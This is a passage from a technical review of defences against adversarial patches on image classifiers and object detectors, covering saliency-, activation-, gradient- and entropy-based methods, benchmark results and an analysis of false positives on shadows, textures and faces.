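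5. Compute a score d for the whole image. If d exceeds a limit λ₀, black out the pixels where M̃ is above 0.5. Otherwise, leave the image unchanged.

The averaging in step 2 removes isolated responses. In a 3 by 3 window, one neuron with a Z-score of 9 and eight with a score of 0 average 1, whereas nine neurons with a score of 5 average 5. The large windows find the general area, and the small ones refine its outline.

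Each soft threshold is a tiny neural network with one input and four adjustable numbers:

output = sigmoid(w₂ · tanh(w₁x + b₁) + b₂)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Z-Mask therefore has only eight trained parameters. The score is the average product of the two heat maps inside the mask:

d = Σ(H_S · H_D · M̃) / Σ M̃

A region has to stand out on both maps to raise d. Rossolini and colleagues trained the eight parameters on 500 images with added patches. They designed some of these patches to cause weaker activations, as printed patches do.

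They tested Z-Mask on three object detectors with COCO and on three segmentation networks with Cityscapes. The table gives mean average precision for the detectors and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for the segmentation networks. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The patches measured 200 by 200 pixels on COCO and 600 by 300 on Cityscapes, where they covered about 9% of the image. The random patch is the same size but has no adversarial pattern.

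| Victim model | Clean, undefended | Clean, Z-Mask | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, Z-Mask | Random patch, undefended | Random patch, Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.301 |
| SSD (detector) | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.208 |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.305 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| DDRNet (segmentation) | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.532 | 0.691 | 0.761 | 0.731 |
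| BiSeNet (segmentation) | 0.687 | 0.684 | 0.220 | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.650 |
| ICNet (segmentation) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.430 | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.768 |

A random patch hides as much of the scene as an adversarial one, so the undefended score with a random patch is a fair target for the defence. With Z-Mask, the score under attack came close to this target on the three detectors and matched it on ICNet, but fell short by 0.07 on DDRNet. On clean images, Z-Mask lowered the score by at most 0.011, on SSD. These scores are averages over a whole dataset, so they don't show how many clean images Z-Mask masked. On DDRNet, it lowered the score for random patches from 0.761 to 0.731, which suggests that it also reacts to harmless but unfamiliar squares.

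Rossolini and colleagues compared APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs that each contain a printed patch, with 1,000 clean COCO images. If one image is picked at random from each set, Z-Mask gives the patched one the higher score 98.6% of the time with Faster R-CNN and 98.7% with RetinaNet. The *Fast Patch Detection Algorithm* reached 96.0% and 95.3%. But the two sets come from different photographers and scenes, so the separation may partly reflect those differences rather than the patches. A fairer test would use photographs of the same scenes with and without the patch.

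### Damping strong features without locating them

Yu and colleagues use large norms differently. Their defence, feature norm clipping, inserts a step into the network that limits the length of feature vectors. In its basic form, clipping with a limit c replaces each vector f with:

f′ = f · min(1, c / ‖f‖)

With c = 5, the vector (6, 8) becomes (3, 4), keeping its direction but halving its length. In the earlier example, a patch needed about 34 points at each of four positions to outweigh 45 positions with 3 points each. If clipping limits every position to 5 points, the patch can contribute at most 20 points, and "banana" wins by 135 to 20.

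The method has no trainable parameters and needs no window size or limit on the number of patches. It also doesn't have to decide whether an image is under attack. Yu and colleagues report better robustness against attackers with full access to the network, and "satisfactory" accuracy on clean images. They continued this work in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (2025, first online in 2023).

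The drawback of clipping is that it reduces every strong feature, whether it comes from a patch or a real object. Suppose a small bird sits on a fence. The bird contributes 10 points to "bird" at each of four positions, and the fence contributes 0.5 points to "fence" at each of the other 45, so "bird" scores higher, 40 to 22.5. With a limit of 5 points per position, "bird" drops to 20 and the image is labeled "fence". The clean photograph now has the wrong label, with no alarm, no black square to show why, and no candidate region that a second test could clear. Z-Mask can leave an image unchanged when its score is low, but clipping affects every image with a feature vector above the limit.

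### Which layer to examine

A shallow layer can locate a strong activation precisely, but its neurons respond to edges and simple patterns anywhere in the image. Deeper neurons respond to more complex features, such as parts of objects, so an abnormal response should be more informative. However, their activation maps are coarse, which also limits Grad-CAM. For a 224 by 224 image, the last activation map of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions.

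The two main groups of researchers disagree about whether shallow or deep layers better separate patches from natural objects. The Themis paper and *ScaleCert* favour the first layer, on the grounds that clean images also contain important deep features. Rossolini and colleagues found that shallow maps locate a patch well but distinguish it poorly from harmless regions, whose strong activations tend not to persist in deeper layers.

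The disagreement is partly about definitions. Han and colleagues call a deep neuron important if it contributes strongly to the output, as some neurons do in any confidently classified image. Rossolini and colleagues look for deep activations that are unusual compared with those on clean images. A photograph of a banana may activate many important deep neurons without producing any unusual activations. The two groups also use their shallow maps differently, since Themis only has to propose candidates for a later check.

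*PatchGuard* avoids the choice by redesigning the network so that each deep neuron has a small receptive field. A position in the deep map then still corresponds to a small part of the image, so the defense can use a window to find the region with the most evidence for each class and remove it. However, the small receptive fields make the network worse at combining information from distant parts of a scene. In a comparison by Han and colleagues for patches covering 1% of an ImageNet photograph, the better of two *PatchGuard* versions labelled 55.0% of clean images correctly, against 62.8% for *ScaleCert*.

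Rossolini's thesis lists the layers Z-Mask uses for five of the models in the table. The second heat map adds a deeper layer only for RetinaNet and ICNet, even though Z-Mask is often described as combining shallow and deep layers. For DDRNet and BiSeNet, both heat maps come from the same layer and differ only in how Z-Mask averages them. For Faster R-CNN, even the "deep" map uses only layers from the beginning of the network. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much the deep layers contribute. Rossolini and colleagues chose the layers by hand and acknowledge that they don't know why patches affect some layers more than others. A defender with a different victim model would have to search for suitable layers again.

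## Finding a patch from pixel gradients and entropy

A defence based on activations has to be adapted to each victim model. Some detectors avoid this by examining only the image. They look for busy patterns, because many patches have sharper contrasts or a wider mix of pixel values than the scene around them. These measures are not strictly saliency, because they do not depend on the model's output, but the defences apply thresholds to them in the same way.

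### Pixel gradients and output gradients

A pixel gradient measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In a row with the values 0.2 0.2 0.9 0.9, it is 0.7 at the step in the middle and 0 elsewhere. It depends only on the image, whereas Hayes's saliency maps use the gradient of the model's output.

Pixel gradients and saliency maps can disagree completely. A plain white sign may determine the model's output and still have no pixel gradient except along its border. A gravel path has a high pixel gradient everywhere, even if it has no effect on the output. A detector based on pixel gradients therefore cannot show whether a busy region affects the prediction, but it needs no backward pass and avoids saturation in the model's gradients.

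### Local Gradients Smoothing

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that both the LaVAN squares and the toaster patch concentrate sharp changes in one place. Their defence, LGS, darkens such places before the image reaches the classifier:

1. At each pixel, combine the horizontal and vertical differences into one gradient magnitude: ‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²), where a and b are the two directions.
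2. Rescale the magnitudes so that they run from 0 to 1 within the image: g = (‖∇x‖ − min) / (max − min).
3. Divide the map into windows of 15 by 15 pixels that overlap by 5 pixels. If the mean of g in a window is above γ = 0.1, keep its values. Otherwise, set them to 0. Call the resulting map ḡ.
4. Multiply the image by a damping factor: T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λḡ), with λḡ limited to the range from 0 to 1.

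Naseer and colleagues tried values of λ from 1.5 to 2.3. At 2.3, a pixel with ḡ = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with ḡ above about 0.43 turns black. Despite the name, the formula darkens the pixels with the sharpest contrasts instead of blurring them. It leaves flat areas unchanged, even inside a flagged window.

Averaging gradients over windows keeps LGS from darkening isolated edges. Each window is 15 by 15 pixels, so a single vertical edge one pixel wide, at the maximum value of 1, gives a mean of 15/225 = 0.07, which is below the threshold. Two such edges in the same window give 0.13, and LGS darkens both. Without the windows, LGS would darken every edge in the picture, which Naseer and colleagues found lowered accuracy on clean images.

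They tested LGS on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with Inception v3 as the victim model. They put LaVAN squares at random positions along the image border, where the squares were least likely to cover the main object. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly and includes results from their own run of Hayes's defence.

| Defence | Clean | 42-pixel patch (2%) | 52-pixel patch (3%) | 60-pixel patch (4%) |
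|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 64.1 | 55.7 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Hayes | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |

With λ at 2.3, LGS did almost as well on attacked images as on clean ones, so most of the remaining loss came from the defence itself. Hayes's defence did worse on clean images than on attacked ones. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the saliency map, which tends to mark the photographed object when the image is clean. A pixel gradient doesn't single out the object in this way, although the gradients of a patterned object can still exceed the threshold.

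LGS relies on patches having many sharp contrasts, which depends partly on how the attacker makes them. In *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing*, Cheng and Wang started optimising a "baseball" patch from a picture resembling the target class instead of from random noise. The finished patch had far fewer sharp changes and also scored better on the attack's own objective.

### What entropy measures

Entropy measures how evenly the pixels in a window are spread over the possible values. If p_v is the share of pixels with the value v, the Shannon entropy is:

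H = −Σ p_v log₂ p_v

A window of one colour has an entropy of 0 bits. With 256 grey levels, the maximum is 8 bits, when all levels are equally common. The positions of the pixels make no difference, so entropy and the pixel gradient can rank the same patterns very differently:

| Pattern in a window of 50 by 50 pixels | Pixel gradient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | zero | 0 bits |
| Left half black, right half white | high along one line | 1 bit |
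| Fine black-and-white checks | high throughout | 1 bit |
| Smooth shading from black to white | low throughout | 5.6 bits |
| Random grey noise | high throughout | about 7.9 bits |

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) compared the entropy of windows of this size from ordinary photographs and from adversarial patches, some their own and some from other papers. The mean entropy of the patches was at least about 30% higher, but the two distributions overlapped slightly because photographs vary so much. They also tracked a patch's entropy while optimising it with the method of Brown and colleagues. The patch started as a uniform square, and its entropy soon passed the average for photographs and approached that of random noise.

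They suggest that a patch may need high entropy because it has to fit a lot of information into a small area, but acknowledge having no proof. The tracking experiment shows where an unconstrained optimiser ends up, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to make a low-entropy patch. Tarchoun and colleagues tried to make one, and it lost most of its effect, but other attackers might find a better method.

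### Jedi

The Jedi defence turns an entropy map into a mask and repaints the masked area:

1. Slide a window across the image and compute the entropy at each position.
2. Keep the positions above a threshold calculated for this image.
3. Remove scattered clusters of high entropy, which in natural images mostly come from edges.
4. Pass the remaining map through an autoencoder, a small neural network that here completes partial patch shapes.
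5. Fill the completed mask by inpainting, and run the victim model on the result.

The threshold in step 2 is:

thr = μ_clean + (w_tolerance + w_image) · σ_clean

Here μ_clean and σ_clean are the mean and standard deviation of local entropy in known clean images. The defender sets w_tolerance according to how much risk is acceptable, and w_image depends on the entropy distribution of the current image. If μ_clean is 4 bits, σ_clean is 1 bit, w_tolerance is 1 and w_image is 0.5, the threshold is 5.5 bits. If w_image is 1 instead, the threshold rises to 6 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues adopted this formula after finding that performance varied strongly across fixed thresholds between about 5 and 6.1 bits.

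The high-entropy area rarely matches the outline of the patch, since part of a patch may be plain and part of the background busy. The autoencoder, which has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, corrects this mismatch. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks with the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches, so it learned to turn fragments into whole patches. Because of this training, the autoencoder is probably less reliable for unfamiliar shapes and could also expand a compact natural texture into something patch-shaped.

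Jedi inpaints the masked area from its edge inwards, filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of the known pixels nearby. The weights follow the direction of local lines and edges. Jedi repairs images but does not raise an alarm, so to compare it with detectors, Victorica and colleagues added a rule that reports an attack if the model's output changes after the inpainting.

Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located if the mask's intersection over union with it was above 0.5. This measure divides the area shared by the mask and patch by the total area they cover, so missed parts of the patch and false positive pixels both lower it. On ImageNet with LaVAN patches, Jedi located 87.2% of patches, LGS 44.5% and *Jujutsu* 10.9%. On Pascal VOC 2007 with the patch of Brown and colleagues, Jedi located 90.7%, LGS 34.3% and *Jujutsu* 19.2%. The measure puts LGS at a disadvantage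 because LGS marks individual contrasts rather than a whole region and can disable a patch without covering it.

In one result from the same table, LGS scores higher than Jedi, with 73.1% against 38.8%. This result is for naturalistic patches, which imitate ordinary pictures, on the INRIA photographs of pedestrians. The paper's stated range for Jedi, 85.3 to 93.5%, leaves it out, and the text says that Jedi handles naturalistic patches well and LGS struggles with them. The two numbers may have been swapped, but the paper offers no explanation.

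Busy backgrounds appear to make Jedi's repair harder. On CASIA, an indoor dataset, a patch against the YOLO detector reduced average precision from 91.5% to 39.6%, and Jedi raised it to 88.2%. On INRIA, which Tarchoun and colleagues describe as an outdoor, high-entropy setting, the same type of patch reduced average precision from 53.2% to 12.2%, and Jedi raised it to 28.0%. Jedi recovered about 94% of the lost precision on CASIA and 39% on INRIA. The datasets also differ in other ways, so background texture may not explain the entire gap.

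Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) build on the same observation, using edge detection to locate printed patches. They report an intersection over union of more than 88% on images from APRICOT and COCO that contain a patch. That figure doesn't cover clean images, so it doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms.

Wang, Ni and colleagues use both entropy and pixel gradients in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*. They argue that measures taken over a whole image miss patches that are tiny, have irregular outlines or resemble the background, because the rest of the scene dilutes the signal. Their system first runs the object detector with a very low confidence threshold, such as 0.1 instead of 0.5. A patch that hides a person usually pushes the detector's score below the normal threshold but not to zero, so the detector still returns the person's box. The system then computes entropy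 and gradient maps inside each box, where a small patch takes up a larger share of the area. This relies on their assumption that the patch is on or near a protected object.

### Combining image measures with saliency

A defence can flag only regions that are both busy, as measured by pixel gradients or entropy, and influential, according to a saliency map. It should then leave a busy but irrelevant background alone. The benefit depends on how often the two measures wrongly flag the same pixels. Suppose the image measure flags 10% of the pixels in clean images and the saliency map flags 20%. If the errors are independent, both flag only 2% of the pixels. If the busy pixels all belong to the photographed object, which the saliency map also highlights, both still flag 10%. Requiring both measures can also miss more patches, since a patch has to exceed two thresholds.

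Cheng and Wang tested two such combinations with LGS in 2022. For the saliency map, they took the gradient of a loss based on the five most likely classes, because a partly successful patch may not support the top class alone. Their saliency-map-based method, SLGS, marks every pixel whose saliency is above the map's mean. It cleans up the marks by shrinking them twice and expanding them three times, and then applies LGS only inside the marked area:

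T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ · D ⊙ g)

D is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside, and g is the windowed gradient map from LGS. The weighted method, WLGS, replaces D with the saliency map, rescaled from 0 to 1. With λ = 3.5, LGS turns a pixel with g = 0.6 black. SLGS leaves that pixel unchanged if it lies outside the marked area, and WLGS removes 21% of its brightness if its rescaled saliency is 0.1.

Cheng and Wang used 5,000 ImageNet validation images, resized to 400 by 400 pixels, and always put the patch near the top right corner. The table shows the percentage of images labeled correctly with λ = 3.5. Each attack has its own clean baseline because they reported the experiments separately.

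| Victim model and attack | Images | No defence | LGS | SLGS | WLGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LaVAN, 52 pixels | clean | 72.2 | 64.3 | 68.2 | 65.4 |
| VGG16, LaVAN, 52 pixels | attacked | 0.5 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| VGG16, patch of Brown and colleagues, 90 pixels | clean | 71.7 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| VGG16, patch of Brown and colleagues, 90 pixels | attacked | 0.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 24.0 |
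| Inception v3, patch of Brown and colleagues, 90 pixels | clean | 79.6 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 |
| Inception v3, patch of Brown and colleagues, 90 pixels | attacked | 0.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 65.4 |

On VGG16 in the first experiment, SLGS cut the accuracy loss on clean images from 8.0 percentage points to 4.0 and also did better on attacked images. On Inception v3, the gains were under one point. With LaVAN patches on that network, LGS alone lost only about one point on clean images at λ = 2.3, and neither combination made much difference. The saliency map therefore helped most where LGS alone reduced accuracy the most.

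WLGS was much less reliable, and its accuracy on VGG16 fell to 24.0% under the larger patch. Cheng and Wang attribute this to the size of the patch. The rescaling probably also contributes, because a few extreme pixels can push the weights of most of a patch close to zero, so the patch keeps nearly all its contrast. SLGS avoids this by treating all pixels above the mean alike.

Cheng and Wang also measured how much each method altered an image, using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. Over 1,000 images, the average was 0.971 for LGS, 0.981 for WLGS and 0.987 for SLGS. These scores give only indirect support for their claim that saliency reduces false smoothing, because they don't separate changes to the patch from changes to the rest of the image. Cheng and Wang did not count false positive pixels. In the failures they inspected, the classifier had usually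 been unsure of the clean image or mislabelled it.

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) studies patches that hide people from object detectors such as YOLO. Its first detector searched a Grad-CAM map for traces of a patch, but the same work produced new patches that could evade it. A revised version looks for regions with both high entropy and a high score on Guided Grad-CAM, the product of a Grad-CAM map and a guided-backpropagation map. This rule is similar in principle to SLGS but uses entropy instead of the pixel gradient.

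### Patterns that cover a whole garment

An attacker can print an adversarial pattern across an entire shirt instead of confining it to a small square. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, tested LGS and Jedi against such clothing and proposed a defence that measures contrast at several scales.

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) uses a wavelet transform, which compares adjacent pixels, then the averages of small blocks, then the averages of larger blocks. In the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, the pixels within each pair are equal, so there is no contrast at the finest scale. The averages of the pairs are 0 1 0 1, so there is strong contrast at the next scale. ASD blurs every region whose contrast exceeds a threshold at any of three scales. Detection at coarse scales may flag the outline of a small,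 distant person as a pattern and cause the whole person to be blurred out, so ASD repeats the detection with different numbers of scales and merges the results.

Zhang and colleagues combined every defence with a detector trained on images with faint adversarial noise, a method called adversarial training. The attacks were designed to account for each defence. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision, in percent, at detecting people. The first two attacks use patches on pedestrians in INRIA photographs, and the last two cover the clothing of computer-rendered people.

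| Defence, with adversarial training | Clean INRIA | Flat patch | Larger patch on a T-shirt | Tiled clothing pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Jedi | 91.2 | 72.0 | 30.2 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| LGS | 95.0 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| ASD | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Jedi helped against both patches but hardly changed the results for clothing. With FCOS, another object detector, Jedi made the clothing results worse, lowering average precision from 30.1% to 21.5% for the tiled pattern and from 18.3% to 9.5% for camouflage. LGS helped against both patches and both clothing patterns on both detectors, although camouflage still defeated it more than half the time.

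The designs of the two defences suggest some reasons. Jedi's autoencoder learned the shapes of patches, but a garment has a different outline that changes with the wearer's pose. The camouflage contains only four colours, so its entropy before shading and blur is at most 2 bits, far below the thresholds that Tarchoun and colleagues explored. LGS doesn't need a complete shape, but large blocks of colour have few edges per window. With stripes more than about 10 pixels wide, the average gradient falls below 0.1 even if every edge has the maximum value. Even if a defence finds the entire pattern, repainting the garment may remove most of the person.

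Another experiment tested whether an effective patch needs strong contrast. Zhang and colleagues restricted a patch to pixel values between 0.415 and 0.585, which kept its contrast below ASD's threshold. Against ASD with an ordinary detector, this patch reduced average precision to 58.8%, compared with 71.7% for an attack without the restriction. Adversarial training restored it to 92.7%. The result suggests that an effective patch does not need strong contrast. It does not establish whether the patch needs high entropy, because about 44 grey levels fit into the restricted range, so the patch can still have up to 5.5 bits of entropy.

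ASD's lead over the older methods may be smaller in an independent comparison. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of LGS because they found no official code, and they ran Jedi with its published settings on attacks it was not designed for. On COCO, which contains many kinds of object, ASD with adversarial training also lowered mean average precision on clean images from 0.374 to 0.349, a drop that the INRIA figures do not show.

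## Why shadows, textures and salient objects are mistaken for patches

Each measure described so far captures a property that patches tend to have, such as sharp contrast or influence on the output. The detector flags any region that has enough of that property, whether or not it is a patch. A gravel path, for instance, can have as much contrast as a patch.

Nobody seems to have established which natural regions cause the most false positives. There appear to be no published counts by cause for the methods that use gradients or activations, and no documented errors on shadows. We can still calculate from the formulas how a shadow or texture would score, but these calculations are inferences and don't show how often the errors happen in practice.

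### Shadows

A hard-edged shadow on a plain wall is a single step in brightness. Even at full contrast, one edge gives a 15-pixel-wide LGS window a mean gradient of only 1/15, or 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.1. But railings or their shadow can put five edges in the same window, which raises the mean to 5/15, or 0.33, at full contrast. Five weaker edges still pass the threshold if their normalised gradient is above 0.3.

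Entropy depends on the mix of grey levels, so extra edges make little difference to it. A wall with one lit shade and one dark shade has at most 1 bit of entropy, whether the shadow has one edge or 20. Camera noise with a standard deviation of two grey levels would add about 3 bits, bringing the total to about 4. That is still below the fixed thresholds of about 5 to 6.1 bits that Tarchoun and colleagues tried for Jedi.

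A soft shadow that fades evenly from white to black over 50 pixels has the opposite effect, with an entropy of 5.6 bits but a pixel gradient of only about 0.02. The table compares these cases with gravel in which each pixel takes a random value from 64 neighbouring grey levels. The assumed values are 1 for the strongest pixel gradient in the photograph and 5.5 bits for Jedi's threshold.

| Natural region | Mean pixel gradient | Flagged by LGS (above 0.1) | Entropy | Above Jedi's threshold (5.5 bits) |
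|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard shadow edge on a plain wall | 0.07 | no | at most 1 bit | no |
| Shadow of railings, five edges per window | 0.33 | yes | at most 1 bit | no |
| Soft shadow, fading over 50 pixels | 0.02 | no | 5.6 bits | yes |
| Gravel with 64 grey levels | about 0.13 | yes | 6 bits | yes |

A hard shadow can also push a texture's entropy above the detection threshold. Suppose sunlit gravel has 40 neighbouring grey levels, all equally common, which gives 5.3 bits. Shade halves the brightness and compresses these into 20 darker levels, which gives 4.3 bits. A window that lies half in the sun and half in the shade contains both sets of levels. Its entropy is the average of the two values plus 1 bit for whether a pixel is in sun or shade, or 5.8 bits. With a threshold of 5.5 bits, a band along the shadow's edge would exceed it, but the gravel on either side would not.

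The filters in a network's first layer respond to edges, including the edge of a hard shadow. A single edge is unlikely to cause a false alarm in Themis, however, because Themis requires a dense block of strong activations. In the first layer of ResNet-50, a vertical edge falls inside the receptive fields of only three neurons per row. That is 19% of a window 16 neurons wide, and Themis requires 85%. If railings have an edge every 3 pixels, every 7-pixel-wide receptive field in the window contains two edges. Whether the activations are then strong enough depends on how well the spacing matches a filter.

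Z-Mask should be less sensitive to shadows because it compares each activation with the normal range for clean images. If the 500 calibration images include enough outdoor photographs, which have many hard edges, an ordinary shadow will not produce an unusual Z-score. Calibrating on indoor images would give less protection against false alarms from outdoor shadows.

### Textures and print

Texture can affect pixel gradients, entropy and early activations at once. Tarchoun and colleagues chose the Pascal photographs for one of their tests because the backgrounds range from very low entropy, such as clear sky, to very high entropy, such as cities and forests. Jedi deletes scattered clusters, which may work for the outline of a roof. But a hedge or a bed of gravel has high entropy throughout, so it forms one large connected area that this step will not remove.

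Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph that contains several patches. The heatmap of the whole image marked parts of the background, put some patches in the wrong place and missed the smallest ones. When they analysed the box around each possible object separately, they could identify every patch. Cropping removes the background but does not improve the saliency measure, so a patterned shirt inside a box could still score as high as a patch.

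Wang and colleagues' system also blurs each crop before computing one of its heatmaps. They reason that blur weakens the contrast of many natural textures, while patches keep abrupt colour blocks and edges. For example, averaging each pair of neighbours in the row 0 1 0 1 0 1 gives 0.5 everywhere, so the texture disappears. The same averaging turns 0 0 0 1 1 1 into 0 0 0.5 1 1, which keeps the edge. Blurring should therefore suppress gravel but not the edge of a large shadow, the frame of a shop window or big lettering. It would also weaken a patch made of pixel-sized noise. Wang and colleagues report that their system works under extreme lighting and on abstract paintings, which are probably the tests closest to hard shadows and busy prints.

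Printed images are a harder case than gravel because some patches are designed to look like harmless pictures. The Flower patch, which researchers have used to attack person detectors, resembles a flower. An ordinary floral print on a shirt could have the same contrasts and mix of colours. If so, a measure that depends only on pixel statistics can't tell them apart, even if only one of them hides the wearer from the model.

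A complex background can cause a false alarm even in a defence that doesn't look for unusual regions. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a defence that adds a small pattern, called a canary, to the image. If the object detector fails to find the canary, the defence reports an adversarial patch. The researchers photographed 14 situations with and without a printed patch. In one photograph without a patch, the complex background led to a wrong identification and a false alarm. They believe that more varied training images would reduce such errors. This case doesn't show how often the same background would cause a false alarm in a defence that measures contrast or saliency.

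### The photographed object

A saliency map based on the model's output has a different weakness. On a clean image, it marks the photographed object, as Naseer and colleagues noted. The map is correct, because the object does determine the label, but a detector that treats strong influence as suspicious will mask the object anyway.

The most influential region of an image is often one that the system needs to work correctly. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the salient regions for a vehicle-steering model were the road edges and lane markings. A defence that mistook these for a patch would remove the information the model uses to steer.

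A small object on a plain background may be mistaken for a patch. A bird that fills 40 by 40 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph covers about 3% of it, much the same as a small LaVAN patch. The sky contains little evidence for "bird", so the influential pixels may well form one compact cluster. Hayes's area threshold would not remove this cluster, because it only discards regions that are too small. Hayes expected natural images to avoid false alarms because their influential pixels are spread out, and Sharma and colleagues likewise write that the whole image affects the output when there is no attack, but this is less convincing for images like the bird photograph.

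*Jujutsu* tries to favour patches over objects by measuring density. It computes a SmoothGrad map and draws a box around the highest point. In one attacked image, the highest point lay on a natural feature, so the box missed the patch. Replacing each value with the average of its neighbourhood moved the box onto the patch. The researchers report that averaging let them detect many more attacks.

Averaging cannot stop the defence from selecting a wrong region in a clean image. Every saliency map has a highest point, so the defence draws a box even if the image contains no patch, and the box will usually contain part of the photographed object. The second stage then tests how the contents of the box affect other images, and this test alone determines whether the defence raises a false alarm.

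Guided backpropagation, which Hayes used, behaves partly like an edge detector, so his saliency map may show a sharp shadow or a fence that the classifier ignores, in addition to the object itself. Shadows and background textures should otherwise be less of a problem for gradient-based maps. A shadow on the lawn beside a dog does little to support the label "dog", so the gradient of the output should be low there.

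### Measuring where the mask is wrong

In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a defence's mask lies outside the patch. Their six measures compare the mask with the patch's true position. They argue that the usual scores hide masking outside the patch, because a defence can repaint a bystander's face and the model will still detect the pedestrians.

For one image, let P be the number of pixels in the mask and T the number in the patch. TP is the number of masked pixels on the patch, and FP is the number elsewhere, so P = TP + FP. The last column of the table gives the values for a 1,000-pixel patch and a mask that covers 800 of the patch's pixels and 400 background pixels.

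| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive pixel ratio | sum of FP over all images ÷ sum of P over all images | 33% |
| False positive image ratio | share of images in which FP > 0.1 × TP | counts, since 400 > 80 |
| Patch recall | share of patches with TP / T of at least 0.5 | found |
| Mean coverage of found patches | average of TP / T over the patches found | 80% |
| Mean intersection over union | average of TP / (T + FP) over all images | 57% |
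| Mean precision | average of TP / P over all images | 67% |

If an image contains several patches, the third and fourth measures treat each patch separately. The other four combine all patches into one area.

The pixel ratio divides by the size of the mask because dividing by the size of the image would make errors look tiny. In a photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the 400 wrong pixels in the example are 0.02% of the image, even though they make up a third of the mask.

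The image ratio ignores wrong pixels if they amount to less than 10% of the correctly masked ones, since a mask rarely follows the outline of a patch exactly. This allows a wider margin around large patches than around small ones. If a mask covers a square patch and extends one pixel too far on every side, the extra pixels exceed 10% of the patch whenever it is 40 pixels wide or less, and the image counts as having noticeable false positives. For a patch of 600 by 300 pixels, the mask can extend up to 9 pixels too far on every side without the image being counted.

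### Results on pedestrians and street scenes

Jing and colleagues compared their own defence, SATED, with four existing ones: Jedi, SAC, NutNet and PAD. SATED uses a language model that can also process images. SAC uses a segmentation network trained to outline patches, and NutNet relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the image. PAD, an earlier defence by Jing and other researchers, looks for regions that differ from their surroundings and don't seem to belong to the scene.

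The table shows results for the Flower patch on INRIA pedestrian photographs and for noise-like patches on Cityscapes street scenes. All values are percentages.

| Defence | INRIA: images with noticeable false positives | INRIA: share of mask outside the patch | INRIA: patches found | Cityscapes: images with noticeable false positives | Cityscapes: share of mask outside the patch | Cityscapes: patches found |
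|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5.90 | 3.44 | 4.11 | 33.20 | 10.36 | 100 |
| Jedi | 14.58 | 80.06 | 5.19 | 99.80 | 80.58 | 100 |
| PAD | 87.50 | 61.53 | 55.19 | 98.20 | 57.52 | 100 |
| NutNet | 99.65 | 63.61 | 85.42 | 100 | 65.82 | 100 |

The INRIA percentages fit a test set of 288 images. If that was its size, NutNet produced noticeable false positives in all but one image. Loose outlines around the patches cannot explain most of this, since nearly two thirds of the pixels NutNet masked lay outside the patches. When the images contained a different patch, labelled P1, NutNet found only 7.72% of the patches but still had noticeable false positives in 95.14% of the images, so it was marking natural regions in most images whether or not it found the patch.

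Jedi's 14.58% on INRIA is much lower, but Jedi found only about one Flower patch in 20. Its mean precision was 3.25%, although about 20% of all the pixels it masked lay on a patch. This gap could arise if the mask was empty in most images and Jing and colleagues counted the precision of an empty mask as zero. Jedi's low image ratio would then mean that it usually marked nothing. SAC also found few of the Flower patches, which Jing and colleagues attribute to the lack of natural-looking patches in its training. Its masks were small but mostly correct.

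The Cityscapes test separates the two kinds of error better, because every defence found all the noise patches, which were easy to find. But Jedi, PAD and NutNet also marked other parts of the scene in at least 98% of the images. The area masked by mistake depends on the size of the patch, and Jing and colleagues used two sizes. If the results are for the larger one, which covers about 9% of the image, and Jedi masked the whole patch, then it also masked about 36% of the image by mistake. For the smaller patch, the figure would be about 9%.

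Busy surroundings probably contribute to these errors, but Jedi marked far fewer of the INRIA photographs, which also show outdoor scenes. The two datasets differ in image size and patch type too, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from texture.

Documented false positives include faces and shop windows. Jing and colleagues show examples in which Jedi, PAD and NutNet find Flower patches on pedestrians but also mark large parts of the street. Like a patch, a face is small, has strong local contrasts and differs from the clothing and buildings around it. A shop window combines a sharp frame with many colours and small objects. Jing and colleagues conclude that most false positives occur because the defences lack semantic understanding, meaning they have no information about what a region depicts or whether it belongs in the scene. This is plausible for faces, but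 the researchers did not sort the errors by type, so their results don't show what share fell on faces, windows, shadows or foliage.

### Attacked images and clean images

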